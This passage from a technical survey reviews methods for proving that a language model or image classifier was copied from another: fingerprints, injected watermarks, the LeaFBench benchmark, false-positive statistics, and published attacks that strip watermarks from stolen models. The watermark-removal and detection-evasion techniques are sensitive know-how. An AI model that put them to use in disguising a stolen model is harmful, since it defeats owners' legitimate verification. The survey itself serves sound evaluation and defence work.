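TRAP applies a similar idea to language models. The owner picks an answer that the protected model would be unlikely to give, such as a particular number, and searches for text that makes the model give that answer when added to the end of a prompt. The search method, GCG, repeatedly uses gradients to find candidate token replacements, tests many of them and keeps the best. The resulting suffix often looks like nonsense, but it reliably makes the protected model give the chosen answer.

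An independent model would give that number only by coincidence. If it chose uniformly among 1,000 numbers, the probability would be one in a thousand for each prompt, although real models favour some numbers over others. A match is therefore strong evidence that the model is a copy, but a failure to match is much weaker evidence that it is not. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, point out that TRAP's designers wanted to identify one exact model, so they chose suffixes that do not transfer to others. Fine-tuning or quantising a copy can stop the suffix from working.

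RAP-SM, a later scheme that Shao and colleagues describe, addresses this by optimising the prompt on the protected model and several known derivatives at once. The search for conferrable pictures uses surrogates in a similar way.

LLMmap sends a model manually written questions that probe its knowledge and its alignment, the training that shapes behavior such as which requests it refuses. The model does not have to give any particular answer. A neural network converts the responses into a list of numbers. The verifier can compare this list with the protected model's, or use a classifier to decide which known model most likely gave the responses.

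This approach tolerates changes in wording better than a search for one exact answer, but models can give similar answers for different reasons. A model distilled from the protected one may imitate its style, and a match would then be correct only if distilled models count as stolen. A system prompt could also make a direct copy answer differently.

### Targeted counterfactual fingerprinting

Wu and colleagues designed their scheme to recognise modified copies of a model from a single letter of output. The owner records the protected model's normal answer to a multiple-choice question, say B. The owner then takes the answer to which the model assigns the lowest probability, say D, and uses GCG to find a prefix that makes the model output D. The test prompt consists of the prefix, the question and an instruction to reply with one letter.

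A good prompt needs a target answer that is unlikely without the prefix and likely with it. To measure this, Wu and colleagues convert the probability q of the target answer into log-odds, log(q / (1 − q)), which are positive when q is above one half. The margin of a prompt is

Γ = min(log-odds with the prefix, −log-odds without it)

For example, if the prefix raises the probability of D from 2% to 95%, the two values are 2.94 and 3.89, so the margin is 2.94. The owner stops the search once the margin reaches a set level. The owner can then run the prompt repeatedly to check that the answer is stable.

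To verify ownership, the owner sends 20 of these prompts to the suspect model and calculates the share that produce the target letter. An unclear answer counts as a miss. A model that guessed at random among four letters would produce about five of the 20 target letters. The owner needs the protected model's probabilities to construct the prompts, but needs only the suspect model's text output to run the test.

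A larger margin gives the signal more room to survive fine-tuning. But Wu and colleagues found that the strongest prefixes also began to sway independent models, which is why they stop the search early. They express the trade-off as a condition that is sufficient to separate the two groups:

2Γ > ε_D + ε_I

Here ε_D is how much the target's log-odds may fall in a derived model, and ε_I is how much the prefix may raise them in an independent one. In measurements on one protected model, limits of 2.97 for ε_D and 3.98 for ε_I covered 90% of cases, so the margin had to exceed about 3.48. Even at a margin of 4, these limits only guarantee that a derived model gives the target answer at least 74% of the time and an independent one at most 50%. The guarantee does not cover the remaining cases, and an owner cannot know whether a new suspect model is one of them, so confidence in the method has to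 come mainly from tests on real models.

### What owners gain and give up

Fingerprinting avoids the loss of quality and the backdoors that watermarks can bring, and it works on models that are already public. People other than the owner can also do it. Yoon and colleagues, who had no part in developing Pangu or Qwen, could compare the two models because both sets of weights were available. If a responder blocks the prompts used in one dispute, the owner can search the same model for new ones, even after its release.

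Because fingerprinting leaves the model unchanged, the owner has to accept whatever distinguishing features training happened to produce. With TRAP and targeted counterfactual fingerprinting, the owner can choose the target answer, but only from those that some prompt can elicit, and cannot train the model to preserve the response through later changes. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents PROSE, a watermark that gives the owner more control. The owner selects a subject such as medical diagnosis, writes secret templates for how a conclusion should relate its parts, and trains the model to follow them. The pattern can then appear in answers to ordinary medical questions.

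The risk of a false match is also harder to calculate for a fingerprint, because the owner doesn't choose it. NeuralMark's risk can be calculated from the mark's random bits, but the weight statistics of Qwen2.5-14B weren't chosen at random, so researchers have to estimate the risk by testing many independent models.

An owner also cannot strengthen a faint fingerprint without changing the model. Testing more prompts or comparing more layers may reduce measurement error, but it doesn't help if two independent models really are similar in the feature being measured. An owner who uses a watermark can train a longer or more distinctive one into the model before release.

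Nor can a fingerprint show which customer leaked a model such as miqu, because it matches every identical copy equally well.

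## Effectiveness: telling stolen models from independent ones

Most watermarking and fingerprinting schemes classify a suspect model as stolen or independent by checking whether its score passes a threshold. An effective scheme seldom misclassifies a model.

### Two kinds of error

A false positive is an independent model that the test flags as derived, and a false negative is a derived model that the test misses. The false positive rate is the share of independent models that the test flags. The true positive rate is the share of derived models that it flags.

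Suppose a test gives five derived models scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, and gives five independent models scores of 0.70, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The threshold determines the mix of errors:

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.55 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.35 | 100% | 40% |

Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The area under this curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen derived model scores higher than a randomly chosen independent one. In the example, the derived model scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, so the AUC is 0.88. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

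AUC covers all thresholds, including ones that no careful accuser would use. If five of 100 independent models score higher than every derived model and the other 95 score lower than every derived model, the AUC is 0.95. But a verifier who accepts only a 1% false positive rate has to set the threshold above four of those five, and the test then detects no derived models. Some researchers therefore also report the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate.

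That figure matters most when a match leads to an accusation. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, point out that a company may start legal action because of a match, or withdraw a model and retrain it. They add that misses can matter more than false alarms. If an audit finds a security flaw in a base model, a company wants to find every product built on it and may accept a few false alarms.

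Maho and colleagues choose a threshold that keeps the false positive rate below a required level and accept whatever false negatives result. They call control over false negatives an illusion, because nothing limits how far a modified model's answers can move from the original's, even when both models remain accurate. *iSeal* (2025), which describes an injected mark for language models, instead uses the scores of marked and unmarked models to find the threshold with the lowest total expected error. This treats a missed copy and a false accusation as equally bad, which is hard to defend when a false accusation would harm an innocent developer.

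### Calculating the false positive rate

With random secret triggers, an owner can work out the false positive rate without testing any other model. Take 20 trigger pictures, each with a label that the owner drew at random from ten. An unmarked classifier has a 10% chance of matching each label. If the verifier requires at least 10 matches, and matches are independent of one another, the probability of a false positive is

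Σ C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 10 to k = 20,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k triggers out of 20. The sum is about 0.000007, or 7 in a million.

The independence comes from the random labels, so the calculation holds for any unmarked model, whatever it predicts. Even a classifier that labels every unfamiliar picture "frog" has a 10% chance of matching each label.

The calculation fails if the owner draws one label and uses it for all 20 pictures. If that label is "frog", the same classifier matches all 20, so its chance of a false positive is one in ten. The calculation also fails if the accuser chooses the triggers after seeing the suspect model's outputs, or tries many trigger sets and presents only the best.

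Language models raise a further difficulty, because nobody knows in advance how often an unmarked model would give a particular answer to a natural question. PROSE, the watermark that Sun and colleagues built from secret sentence structures, combines a measured rate with a calculation. They tested unmarked control models and estimated that a secret structure appears by chance in at most 2.95% of responses. With M questions, a chance rate of at most p₀ and a tolerated false positive rate of α, their threshold is

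τ = M p₀ + √((M/2) ln(1/α)).

For 100 questions and a tolerated rate of one in a thousand, this gives a threshold of 21.5, rounded up to 22. The verifier upholds the claim if more than 22 responses contain a secret structure.

The one-in-a-thousand figure is reliable only if the 2.95% it is based on is accurate. If an independent medical chatbot learned from textbooks that state diagnoses in a similar way, and used one of the structures in 15% of its answers, it would pass the threshold about 2% of the time, roughly twenty times the nominal rate.

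### Estimating it from other models

Most fingerprints involve no random choice by the owner, so their false positive rate can only be estimated. For this reason, Maho and colleagues rejected the idea that fingerprints could replace watermarks. They wrote in 2022 that no fingerprinting scheme, including their own, offers "any formal guarantee on what is in the black-box", and compared fingerprints to human biometric traits.

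In their own tests, they recognised 95.2% of modified image classifiers with 100 queries at a 5% false positive rate, using pictures on which known models disagreed most. With randomly chosen pictures, they recognised 79.4%. They set the threshold using 36,754 comparisons between unrelated models. But all the models were versions of 35 originals, which form only 595 different pairs, so the comparisons provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

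Testing a verification method on only a few independent models provides little evidence that its false positive rate is low. If the method flags none of n independent models, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Flagging none of 30 models is therefore compatible with a rate of 10%, and a claim of 1% requires about 300 models with none flagged.

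The choice of models matters as well as the number. Nikolić and colleagues send a suspect language model random short prompts and count how often its next token matches the protected model's, and how often it matches each of a set of unrelated control models'. They conclude that the suspect is derived from the protected model if it agrees with that model significantly more often than with any control.

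Nikolić and colleagues tested their method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. Between 90% and 95% of the models they flagged as derived were derived, and they found 80% to 90% of the derived models. Their statistical test allows for chance in the choice of prompts, but not for a poor choice of controls. If the suspect agrees with the protected model on 40% of prompts and with the closest control on 30%, the difference will be significant given enough prompts, even though another independent model, trained on data more like the suspect's, might have agreed on 42%. They acknowledge that similar training data can cause false positives.

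#### Two exceptions

Two later tests do give exact false positive rates without changing the model, because they use randomness already in its training. One, which Zhu and colleagues applied to miqu, pairs up similar internal units in the two models. It gives an exact p-value, the probability that two independent models would line up as well as the ones tested, provided that the protected model's training treated all the units in a layer alike, as common training methods do. The owner doesn't have to trust anything the responder says about the suspect's training.

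Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture. Their test identified all 69 pairs with shared ancestry. A thief can defeat it by shuffling a model's units. A version that withstands shuffling does not give exact p-values, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs still behaved much like p-values.

The other test needs only queries to the suspect model. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues use the tendency of language models to remember recent training examples better than earlier ones. The owner takes passages from the training data, measures how probable the suspect model finds each one, and calculates the correlation between these probabilities and the order in which the protected model saw the passages. If the owner shuffled the data at random, an independent model's probabilities cannot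 depend on that order, so any significant correlation is evidence that the suspect model was derived from the protected one.

The correlations were tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1 for unmodified models, but they were clear when measured over many passages. For more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The test also indicated that one published Pythia model was trained on a different version of its dataset from the one in its documentation.

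Each test used between 100,000 and 5 million tokens of queries, and the owner must have kept a record of the training order. An outside verifier would also need to see some of the training data, which many companies don't want to disclose. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. They also found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and one derived from it, which is a serious problem for any method that only measures how similar two models' answers are.

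### LeaFBench

Developers of fingerprints usually test them on models they choose themselves, so their results are hard to compare. Shao and colleagues built LeaFBench to test eight fingerprinting methods on the same 149 language model instances, which come from seven families: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-2B, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-2-7B.

The benchmark covers 13 techniques that developers apply to models after the initial training. Of its 149 instances, 65 are separate sets of weights, including the original models and versions that other people fine-tuned, quantised, merged or distilled. The other 84 are the seven instruction-tuned models (versions trained to follow requests), each running in 12 ways, such as with system prompts, different amounts of randomness in word choice, or access to a document search. Two of these variations imitate simple attempts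 at disguise by rewording the question or adding noise to the output.

Shao and colleagues treated 13 of the original models, six base models and seven instruction-tuned ones, as protected models. They paired each with all 149 instances, which gives 1,937 pairs. These are the overall results:

| Method | What the tester examines | AUC | Accuracy | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
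| HuRef | Weights | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.943 |
| PDF | Weights | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.992 |
| REEF | Internal representations | 0.896 | 0.892 | 0.634 |
| Gradient | Gradients | 0.798 | 0.812 | 0.374 |
| LLMmap | Answers | 0.632 | 0.844 | 0.253 |
| MET | Answers | 0.654 | 0.892 | 0.356 |
| SEF | Answers | 0.581 | 0.879 | 0.282 |
| TRAP | Answers | 0.712 | 0.820 | 0.227 |

PDF is the parameter distribution method that Yoon and colleagues used in the Pangu case, and Gradient adapts TensorGuard. MET (model equality testing) checks statistically whether two sets of answers could come from the same model. SEF, a simple method that Shao and colleagues added for comparison, averages numerical summaries of the answers' meaning.

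The two methods that read the weights directly perform much better than the four that only send queries. At a 1% false positive rate, none of the four detects more than 36% of derived models. TRAP has the highest AUC of the four, 0.712, but the lowest true positive rate, so their ranking depends on the measure used.

#### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, overstates how well the black-box methods work because most pairs in LeaFBench are independent. If a pair counts as derived when both models belong to the same family, the published list of models implies about 279 derived pairs and 1,658 independent ones. A program that always answered "independent" would be right 85.6% of the time.

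That is better than LLMmap, TRAP and Gradient. SEF's accuracy of 87.9% is only about two percentage points above that of the program that does nothing, and its AUC of 0.581 is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

#### Results by modification

Shao and colleagues also report AUC for each way of altering the weights. Adapters, in the second column, are small sets of extra weights that developers train instead of changing the whole model.

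| Method | Fine-tuning | Adapters | Quantisation | Merging | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| PDF | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| REEF | 0.843 | 0.986 | 0.851 | 0.936 | 0.843 |
| Gradient | 0.731 | 0.772 | 0.749 | 0.818 | 0.886 |
| LLMmap | 0.535 | 0.566 | 0.551 | 0.579 | 0.515 |
| MET | 0.505 | 0.509 | 0.589 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
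| SEF | 0.542 | 0.532 | 0.534 | 0.578 | 0.516 |
| TRAP | 0.619 | 0.661 | 0.743 | 0.670 | 0.567 |

Fine-tuning is the most common way to adapt a model, and MET does little better than guessing on fine-tuned models. The black-box methods work better when the weights stay the same and only the deployment changes. For example, TRAP's AUC ranges from 0.697 with a document search to 0.767 with the simple disguises.

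DeepSeek made one of the distilled models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, by training Qwen's weights on the answers of its own R1 model. LeaFBench counts this model as derived from Qwen, whose weights it inherited, and not from R1. The perfect scores for distillation therefore show that HuRef and PDF can still recognise a model after it has been trained on another model's outputs. They give no reason to think that either method can recognise a surrogate of R1, which would share no weights with R1.

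#### Base models

Black-box methods do especially badly when the protected model is a base model, which has been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. TRAP's AUC is 0.889 when the protected model is the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B and 0.504 when it is the base version. For Gemma-2-2B, LLMmap's AUC drops from 0.810 to 0.257. An AUC below 0.5 means independent models usually score higher than derived ones, so the test is worse than guessing.

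Shao and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that base models give more random and varied answers. The benchmark's composition may also contribute. Most of its instances are instruction-tuned models in various deployments, so a test that starts from a base model usually has to detect it after instruction tuning has changed its answers. This difficulty is realistic, since companies that take an open base model often turn it into a chatbot.

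#### How far the results reach

LeaFBench has only seven families, which form 21 pairs, so the 1% false positive rate is based on many comparisons between a few independently trained models. Judging by the near-perfect scores of the weight-based methods, the benchmark also seems to count all members of a family as related. If so, it doesn't test disputes between siblings, meaning models derived from the same base. For example, Qwen2.5-Math and the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B are siblings, but the benchmark would treat the first as a derivative of the second.

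TRAP may have had a slight disadvantage because Shao and colleagues shortened its search for prompts to 100 rounds to save time, though they report that 100 rounds were enough.

Other work is less favourable to the weight-based methods. *SELF* (2025), which proposes a competing method, describes earlier fingerprints of this type as often fragile or prone to false positives. In 2026, Yang and colleagues tested HuRef and PDF on a different collection of models. HuRef identified 89–92% of derived models and PDF 83–92%, even though the comparison allowed 3% false positives. These results are still strong, but an owner should not count on the 99% that PDF reached in LeaFBench.

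### TOPF: scoring the suspect's text

Yang and colleagues argue that black-box methods work poorly because they compare texts, which change from one run to the next. Their method, TOPF (token-level probability fingerprinting), uses probabilities instead. A service that returns only text doesn't reveal its model's probabilities, so the owner calculates the probability that the protected model assigns to that text. A derived model tends to produce words to which its source also assigns a high probability.

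Any good model assigns fairly high probability to fluent text, so a high probability alone proves little. TOPF therefore adds three reference models, which are public models unrelated to the protected one. The owner sends the suspect 20 ordinary prompts, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks. The protected model and the reference models each assign a probability to every token of the suspect's answers, given the text before it. The result for each answer is a table with four rows, one per model, and up to 1,024 columns, one per token.

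A small neural network turns each table into a short list of numbers. The owner trains it beforehand on answers written by the protected and reference models, so that tables from the same author end up close together. The average position of each model's tables is its centre. For a suspect, the owner averages the lists from the 20 answers and measures the cosine similarity s between this average and each centre. The final score is

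score = s₀ × exp(κs₀) / Σ exp(κsₘ),

where s₀ is the similarity to the protected model, the sum covers the protected model and the three references, and κ sets how strongly the comparison favours the closest model. If the similarities are 0.9 to the protected model and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 to the references, and κ is 10, the fraction is 0.93 and the score is 0.84. A suspect gets a high score only if it is close to the protected model and clearly further from the others.

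Yang and colleagues tested TOPF on six protected models. The first three in the table are reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The table shows true positive rates at a 3% false positive rate.

| Protected model | TOPF | Best other black-box method | HuRef |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.926 | 0.833 (CoTSRF) | 0.917 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.889 | 0.778 (CoTSRF) | 0.917 |
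| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.902 | 0.706 (NLL) | 0.909 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.542 | 0.737 (TRAP) | 0.903 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.507 (TRAP) | 0.903 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.867 | 0.693 (TRAP) | 0.893 |

CoTSRF compares features of the models' step-by-step reasoning. NLL, a simpler method related to TOPF, uses the protected model's probabilities without references. On the DeepSeek model, NLL had a higher AUC than TOPF (0.965 against 0.946) but detected only 72% of derived models at the 3% limit. The references therefore seem to help most at the strict thresholds an accuser needs.

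TOPF comes close to HuRef on most of these models without access to the suspect's weights, a large improvement on the black-box results in LeaFBench. But an owner using it would have missed nearly half the models derived from Llama-3.1-8B and none of those derived from Qwen2.5-7B. Yang and colleagues suggest that TRAP did better on Llama because standard models generate text more predictably than reasoning models do. This doesn't explain why TOPF did so much better on Qwen2.5-7B than on Llama, since both are standard models. An owner can't tell from these results how well TOPF would work on a new model, and would have to test it on known derivatives first.

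Merged models are a clear weakness. For the DeepSeek model, TOPF perfectly separated fine-tuned and quantised versions from independent models, but its AUC for merging was 0.114, so independent models usually scored higher than the merged one. Yang and colleagues attribute this to dilution, because a merge mixes the probability patterns of its parents. The collection contained only one merge of that model, so the exact figure means little.

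The samples are generally small. Each protected model had about ten altered versions and several different deployments, so one or two models can noticeably change a true positive rate. Yang and colleagues advise using TOPF "as supporting technical evidence rather than definitive proof", because a false positive could lead to a wrongful accusation.

A good ranking also doesn't guarantee accurate classification. Yang and colleagues set the threshold at the midpoint between the average scores of derived and independent models in a separate sample. With this rule, HuRef classified only 72.75% of suspects correctly for Llama-3.1-8B, although its AUC was 0.903. TOPF's accuracy was 81.67% for the same model and 95.39% for the DeepSeek model.

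### How many accusations would be wrong

Even a low false positive rate can produce many wrong accusations if few of the suspects are guilty. Suppose an owner tests 1,000 models, of which 10 are derived from the protected model and 990 are independent. At a 1% false positive rate, and with the true positive rates from LeaFBench, the expected results are:

| | PDF | TRAP |
|---|---|---|
| Derived models flagged | 9.9 | 2.3 |
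| Independent models flagged | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 50% | 81% |

About half of PDF's flags would be wrong, although it finds almost every derived model. About four-fifths of TRAP's would be wrong. In general, if a share π of the suspects is derived, the probability that a flagged model really is derived is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The results of Nikolić and colleagues depend on this too. Between 90% and 95% of their flags were correct in a collection where derived models were common, and the share would be lower in one where they were rare.

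The same tests are much more convincing when the owner already has good reason to suspect one model. The MiniCPM team, for example, already had the matching code and special tokens as evidence. If such evidence implies a 50% chance of derivation before the test, a flag from PDF would be wrong only 1% of the time and a flag from TRAP about 4%. TRAP would still miss most derived models, so the absence of a flag would be only weak evidence that the suspected model is independent.

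An owner who wants to search a whole model-sharing site needs a far lower false positive rate. If one model in every hundred is derived from the owner's, PDF's rate would have to be about one in 10,000 for 99% of its flags to be correct. Confirming that rate by experiment would require testing about 30,000 independent models without a single false positive, and that is probably far more large language models than have ever been trained from scratch. An owner who planted 20 random triggers before release would have a calculated false positive rate of 7 in a million, and would expect 0.007 false positives among 990 independent models.

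## Robustness against a responder who hides the theft

LeaFBench consists mostly of models that people had altered for their own purposes. Fine-tuning, quantisation, merging and system prompts can each weaken the evidence of ownership, but in these models they do so only by accident. A thief who knows how the test works can look for the change that weakens the evidence most with the fewest drawbacks.

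Many designers test only for accidental damage. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), which describes an injected mark for language models, is a typical example. The marked models kept their marks after quantisation, and most kept them after fine-tuning on general instructions and on medical conversations. These results are useful to an owner whose model circulates among honest developers, but neither quantisation nor fine-tuning was aimed at removing the mark. Nasery and colleagues call resistance to such changes benign robustness and argue that researchers had rarely looked beyond it.

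### What a threat model has to specify

A claim that a scheme is robust means little without a threat model, which describes the attacker's abilities and goals.

The first step is to establish what access the responder has to the model. Someone who holds the weights can retrain them, and someone who also runs the service can refuse queries or edit answers before the verifier sees them. A thief who has only a surrogate is in a weaker position, but extraction may already have removed some of the evidence.

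The threat model must also specify what the thief knows. Cryptographers usually assume that an opponent knows the whole method and lacks only the key. The same assumption suits ownership verification, because researchers publish their methods and often their code. The key is whatever the owner chose at random, such as the trigger questions. It may not stay secret for long, since an owner who goes to court may have to show the responder at least one question and its answer.

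Finally, the threat model needs a limit on how much quality the thief will sacrifice, because anyone can defeat any test by serving a model that produces gibberish.

Nasery and colleagues assume a thief who has the weights, runs a public service and knows the method but not the owner's random choices. They measure the share of the owner's secret queries that no longer produce a match, and the model's remaining quality on four benchmarks covering instructions, mathematics, science and factual recall. They exclude a thief who has another model of equal quality to reword every answer, because such a thief would have little reason to steal. This exclusion favors the owner, because a weaker model might also be able to reword an answer it could not have produced.

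### Ten schemes under attack

In September 2025, Nasery and colleagues reported attacks on ten schemes for language models, of which eight are watermarks in the sense used here and two are fingerprints. One of the watermarks, the perinucleus method, was their earlier work.

They found four weaknesses, each shared by several of the ten schemes. Seven schemes rely on exact matching, so the ownership claim fails if the model does not reproduce a memorised answer exactly. In five, the model gives the memorised answer with far more confidence than it gives ordinary ones, which makes the answer conspicuous to whoever runs the model. Four use queries that look nothing like a customer's question. Finally, the answers to different secret queries share statistical features that can leak into ordinary answers, where a thief can study them.

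The model's overconfidence in the answer is especially hard to avoid, because training it to assign the answer a lower probability would make ordinary fine-tuning more likely to erase the mark. A mark that survives fine-tuning well may therefore be easier for a dishonest host to notice.

The attacks stopped 100% of secret queries from matching for eight schemes, 94% for EditMF and 65% for domain-specific watermarks. In the experiments that Nasery and colleagues describe in detail, the stolen model usually kept at least 90% of its quality, and often more than 95%. They claim in their abstract that the attacks bypass authentication "completely" for all ten schemes, which overstates the result for domain-specific watermarks.

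These percentages count queries, but a verifier has to judge the whole model. EditMF plants invented facts in a model, such as the name of a non-existent novel's hero. With 16 such facts, an attack with a 94% success rate blocks 15 and leaves one match, which is still hard to explain by chance. On a Llama model, with four wordings allowed for each question, the attack stopped only about 70% of the matches, leaving about five.

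The difference is larger for domain-specific watermarks, here a statistical pattern in answers about health. After the attack, about 35 of 100 answers still showed the pattern with a p-value below 0.01, compared with about one expected from an unmarked model. If the answers are independent, an unmarked model would produce 35 or more with a probability of around 10⁻⁴³, so the verifier would still have overwhelming evidence. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that asking more questions helps the owner, but warn that the responder might then work out the subject and block it. They consider this scheme more secure than those based on memorised answers.

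Counting matches cannot help the verifier when every query fails. But some of the 100% failure rates depend on strict matching. When the verifier accepts the secret answer anywhere in the reply, the attack on FPEdit stops only about 90% of matches.

The study covers chat models with roughly one billion and eight billion parameters. It does not cover reasoning models, models that use tools, or tests that read the weights, so it does not show how well HuRef and the parameter distribution method would withstand a determined thief. For future black-box schemes, Nasery and colleagues recommend queries that look ordinary, answers that do not stand out in the model's probabilities, verification that does not depend on exact recall, and secrets that reveal nothing about one another.

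### Schemes built for a hostile responder

*iSeal* (AAAI 2026) assumes a thief who controls both the weights and the software that runs them, and who may tell other thieves whatever a lawsuit reveals. A trusted authority draws a secret key of 32 hexadecimal characters and uses it to build an encoder E, a small network that turns a sentence x into a coded string E(x). The owner fine-tunes the model to turn E(x) back into x. In a dispute, the judge encodes a sentence, sends the string to the suspect model and measures how closely the reply resembles the original sentence. The judge uses a different sentence in each case.

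The encoder is separate from the model, so a thief who has every weight still doesn't have the encoder. The model replies in an error-correcting code, so the judge can recover a sentence after the responder has changed some of it, and the judge also accepts an approximate match. In the designers' tests on 12 language models, iSeal verified every mark under more than ten kinds of attack, while the success rate of earlier marks fell as low as zero.

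The coded strings are not natural language, so iSeal appears to share the weakness of unnatural queries. If a responder refuses to answer them, the judge has nothing to decode. The security proof is also limited. It shows that changing one bit of the sentence changes about half the bits of the coded string, but it treats the encoder as linear, and the encoder in the main experiments has two linear layers. Enough input-output pairs determine a linear function completely, however many output bits a single input bit changes. iSeal claims protection only when the thief has seen a limited number of pairs.

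The mark can also lower a model's performance. According to the extended version of *iSeal*, the larger LLaMA2 model's score on a set of language tests fell from 60% to 59% and Mistral-7B's fell from 64% to 55%, although the paper describes the effect as minimal.

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes LLMPrint, which leaves the protected model unchanged. The method searches for 300 prompts that each make the model slightly more likely to start its reply with one particular word than another, such as "cat" rather than "dog". The verifier counts the prompts for which the suspect model is also more likely to start with the same word, then compares this count with the counts for 13 unrelated models.

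LLMPrint did well against ordinary changes. Hu and colleagues collected 693 fine-tuned and quantised versions of five base models from Hugging Face. Using only the text that suspect models produced, they detected between 81% and 98% of the derived models, depending on the base model and the type of change, and wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of models not derived from the base model. They also detected 64 of 70 merged models. They attribute the misses to damage to the suspect models, since the missed descendants of Mistral-7B had lost about 20 percentage points on a general knowledge test. But the missed descendants of some other base models had lost only five to nine points, so damage may not explain every miss.

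They then took models that LLMPrint had correctly flagged as derived from Llama-3-8B and altered them to avoid detection, with three levels of knowledge:

| What the attacker knows | Altered models still detected |
|---|---|
| The secret prompts and word pairs | 0% |
| The method, its settings and the fixed part of the prompts, but not the word pairs | 16.7% |
| Only the general idea | 96.7% |

Hu and colleagues call this strong robustness and consider the middle attacker better informed than a real one would be. But they published the settings, the fixed part of the prompts and the lists they drew words from, so any reader knows as much as that attacker. An owner could choose different words and a different prompt, which would make the attack harder, though we don't know by how much. Hu and colleagues also give no figures for the quality of the altered models, so we can't tell how much evasion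 degraded them.

Keeping the test inputs secret seems to have worked better for TrFP, a fingerprint that compares how two models' internal calculations unfold. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, the attacker knows the whole method but not the owner's 200 private texts, and fine-tunes the stolen model to look less like the original. For Falcon3-7B, doubling the emphasis on evasion barely reduced the similarity on the private texts any further, and the model performed substantially worse.

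In *Rethinking Removal Attack and Fingerprinting Defense for Model Intellectual Property Protection*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) use the transform from JPEG compression to separate the weights in a layer of an image classifier into coarse and fine patterns. Altering the fine patterns reduced the accuracy of AlexNet, an early classifier, only from 88.3% to 87.6%, but the match scores of four earlier fingerprints fell from 100% to between 39% and 52%. Recognition of Uchida and colleagues' watermark fell to 69%.

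The fingerprint records only the coarse and middle patterns, which the attack left alone, so a perfect match was guaranteed. In a harder test, the thief knew about the fingerprint and changed patterns at random. The match fell below 50% only when 40% of the patterns were changed, which reduced accuracy to 31.7%. A skilled thief would presumably look for less harmful changes, so this is weak evidence of robustness against one. The method also requires access to the suspect model's weights, and it suits networks whose weights have a spatial or sequential structure more than other networks.

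Nasery and colleagues attacked ten schemes, nine of which they had not designed. The robustness results for iSeal, LLMPrint, TrFP and the frequency-based fingerprint come from their own designers, who also chose the attacks. These four schemes may prove less robust when others attack them, since several of the earlier schemes passed their designers' tests and then failed against outside attacks.

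### What CREDIT certifies

An experiment can only show that particular attacks failed, while a certificate is a mathematical guarantee that holds for every case within stated assumptions. CREDIT, by Shen and colleagues, offers a certificate for model owners who serve embeddings to customers and worry that their models will be extracted.

The noise that the owner adds to the embeddings limits how much information any other model can share with them. The mutual information cannot exceed

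β = nΔ²/(2σ²),

where n is the number of inputs, σ is the size of the noise and Δ is the largest difference between the embeddings of two neighbouring inputs. The threshold for calling a model stolen is a fraction of this limit:

τ = β[1 − ρ exp(−Qβ/(ηdn))].

Here Q is the number of queries the thief is assumed to have made, d is the length of the embeddings, and ρ and η are constants between 0 and 1. The threshold rises with Q, because a surrogate trained on more answers should resemble the original more closely.

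The probability of a false alarm is at most exp(−2nτ²/C²) if an independent model shares almost no information with the protected one. The bound on the probability of missing a surrogate assumes that surrogates score above the threshold on average, so it accounts for an unlucky choice of verification inputs but not for a thief who lowers the surrogate's score below the threshold.

The guarantee is loose even when its assumptions hold. The proof gives C = 2(2k + 1) ln n, where k is a setting of the method that estimates mutual information. With 1,000 inputs, as in the experiments, and k = 3, the smallest value tested, C is about 97. Shen and colleagues measured mutual information of about 2.29 for a surrogate and 0.05 for an independent model. With a threshold halfway between these values, the formula only guarantees that each error rate is below about 76%. Lowering this bound to 1% would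 take about 40,000 inputs. The method performed much better in the CIFAR-10 tests, where it separated surrogates from independent models perfectly, but the proof doesn't guarantee that performance.

The assumption about independent models is also doubtful. Two accurate classifiers trained to recognise the same ten categories both encode an image's category. If the categories are equally common, that alone can contribute up to ln 10, or 2.30, to their mutual information. An honest competitor's model should therefore score far above 0.05 and could come close to the surrogate's 2.29. The low figure may arise because Shen and colleagues define an independent model as one trained on unrelated data, or because their estimator misses much of the shared information. Either way, the certificate offers little protection to a rival who builds a good model for the same task.

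Shen and colleagues also tested surrogates altered to share less information with the original. They allowed accuracy to fall by up to 10%, but the strongest attack lowered it only from 73.2% to 69.5%. CREDIT still separated the surrogates from independent models perfectly. However, mutual information, which the attack was meant to reduce, fell only from 2.29 to 2.20, so a more effective attack may exist.

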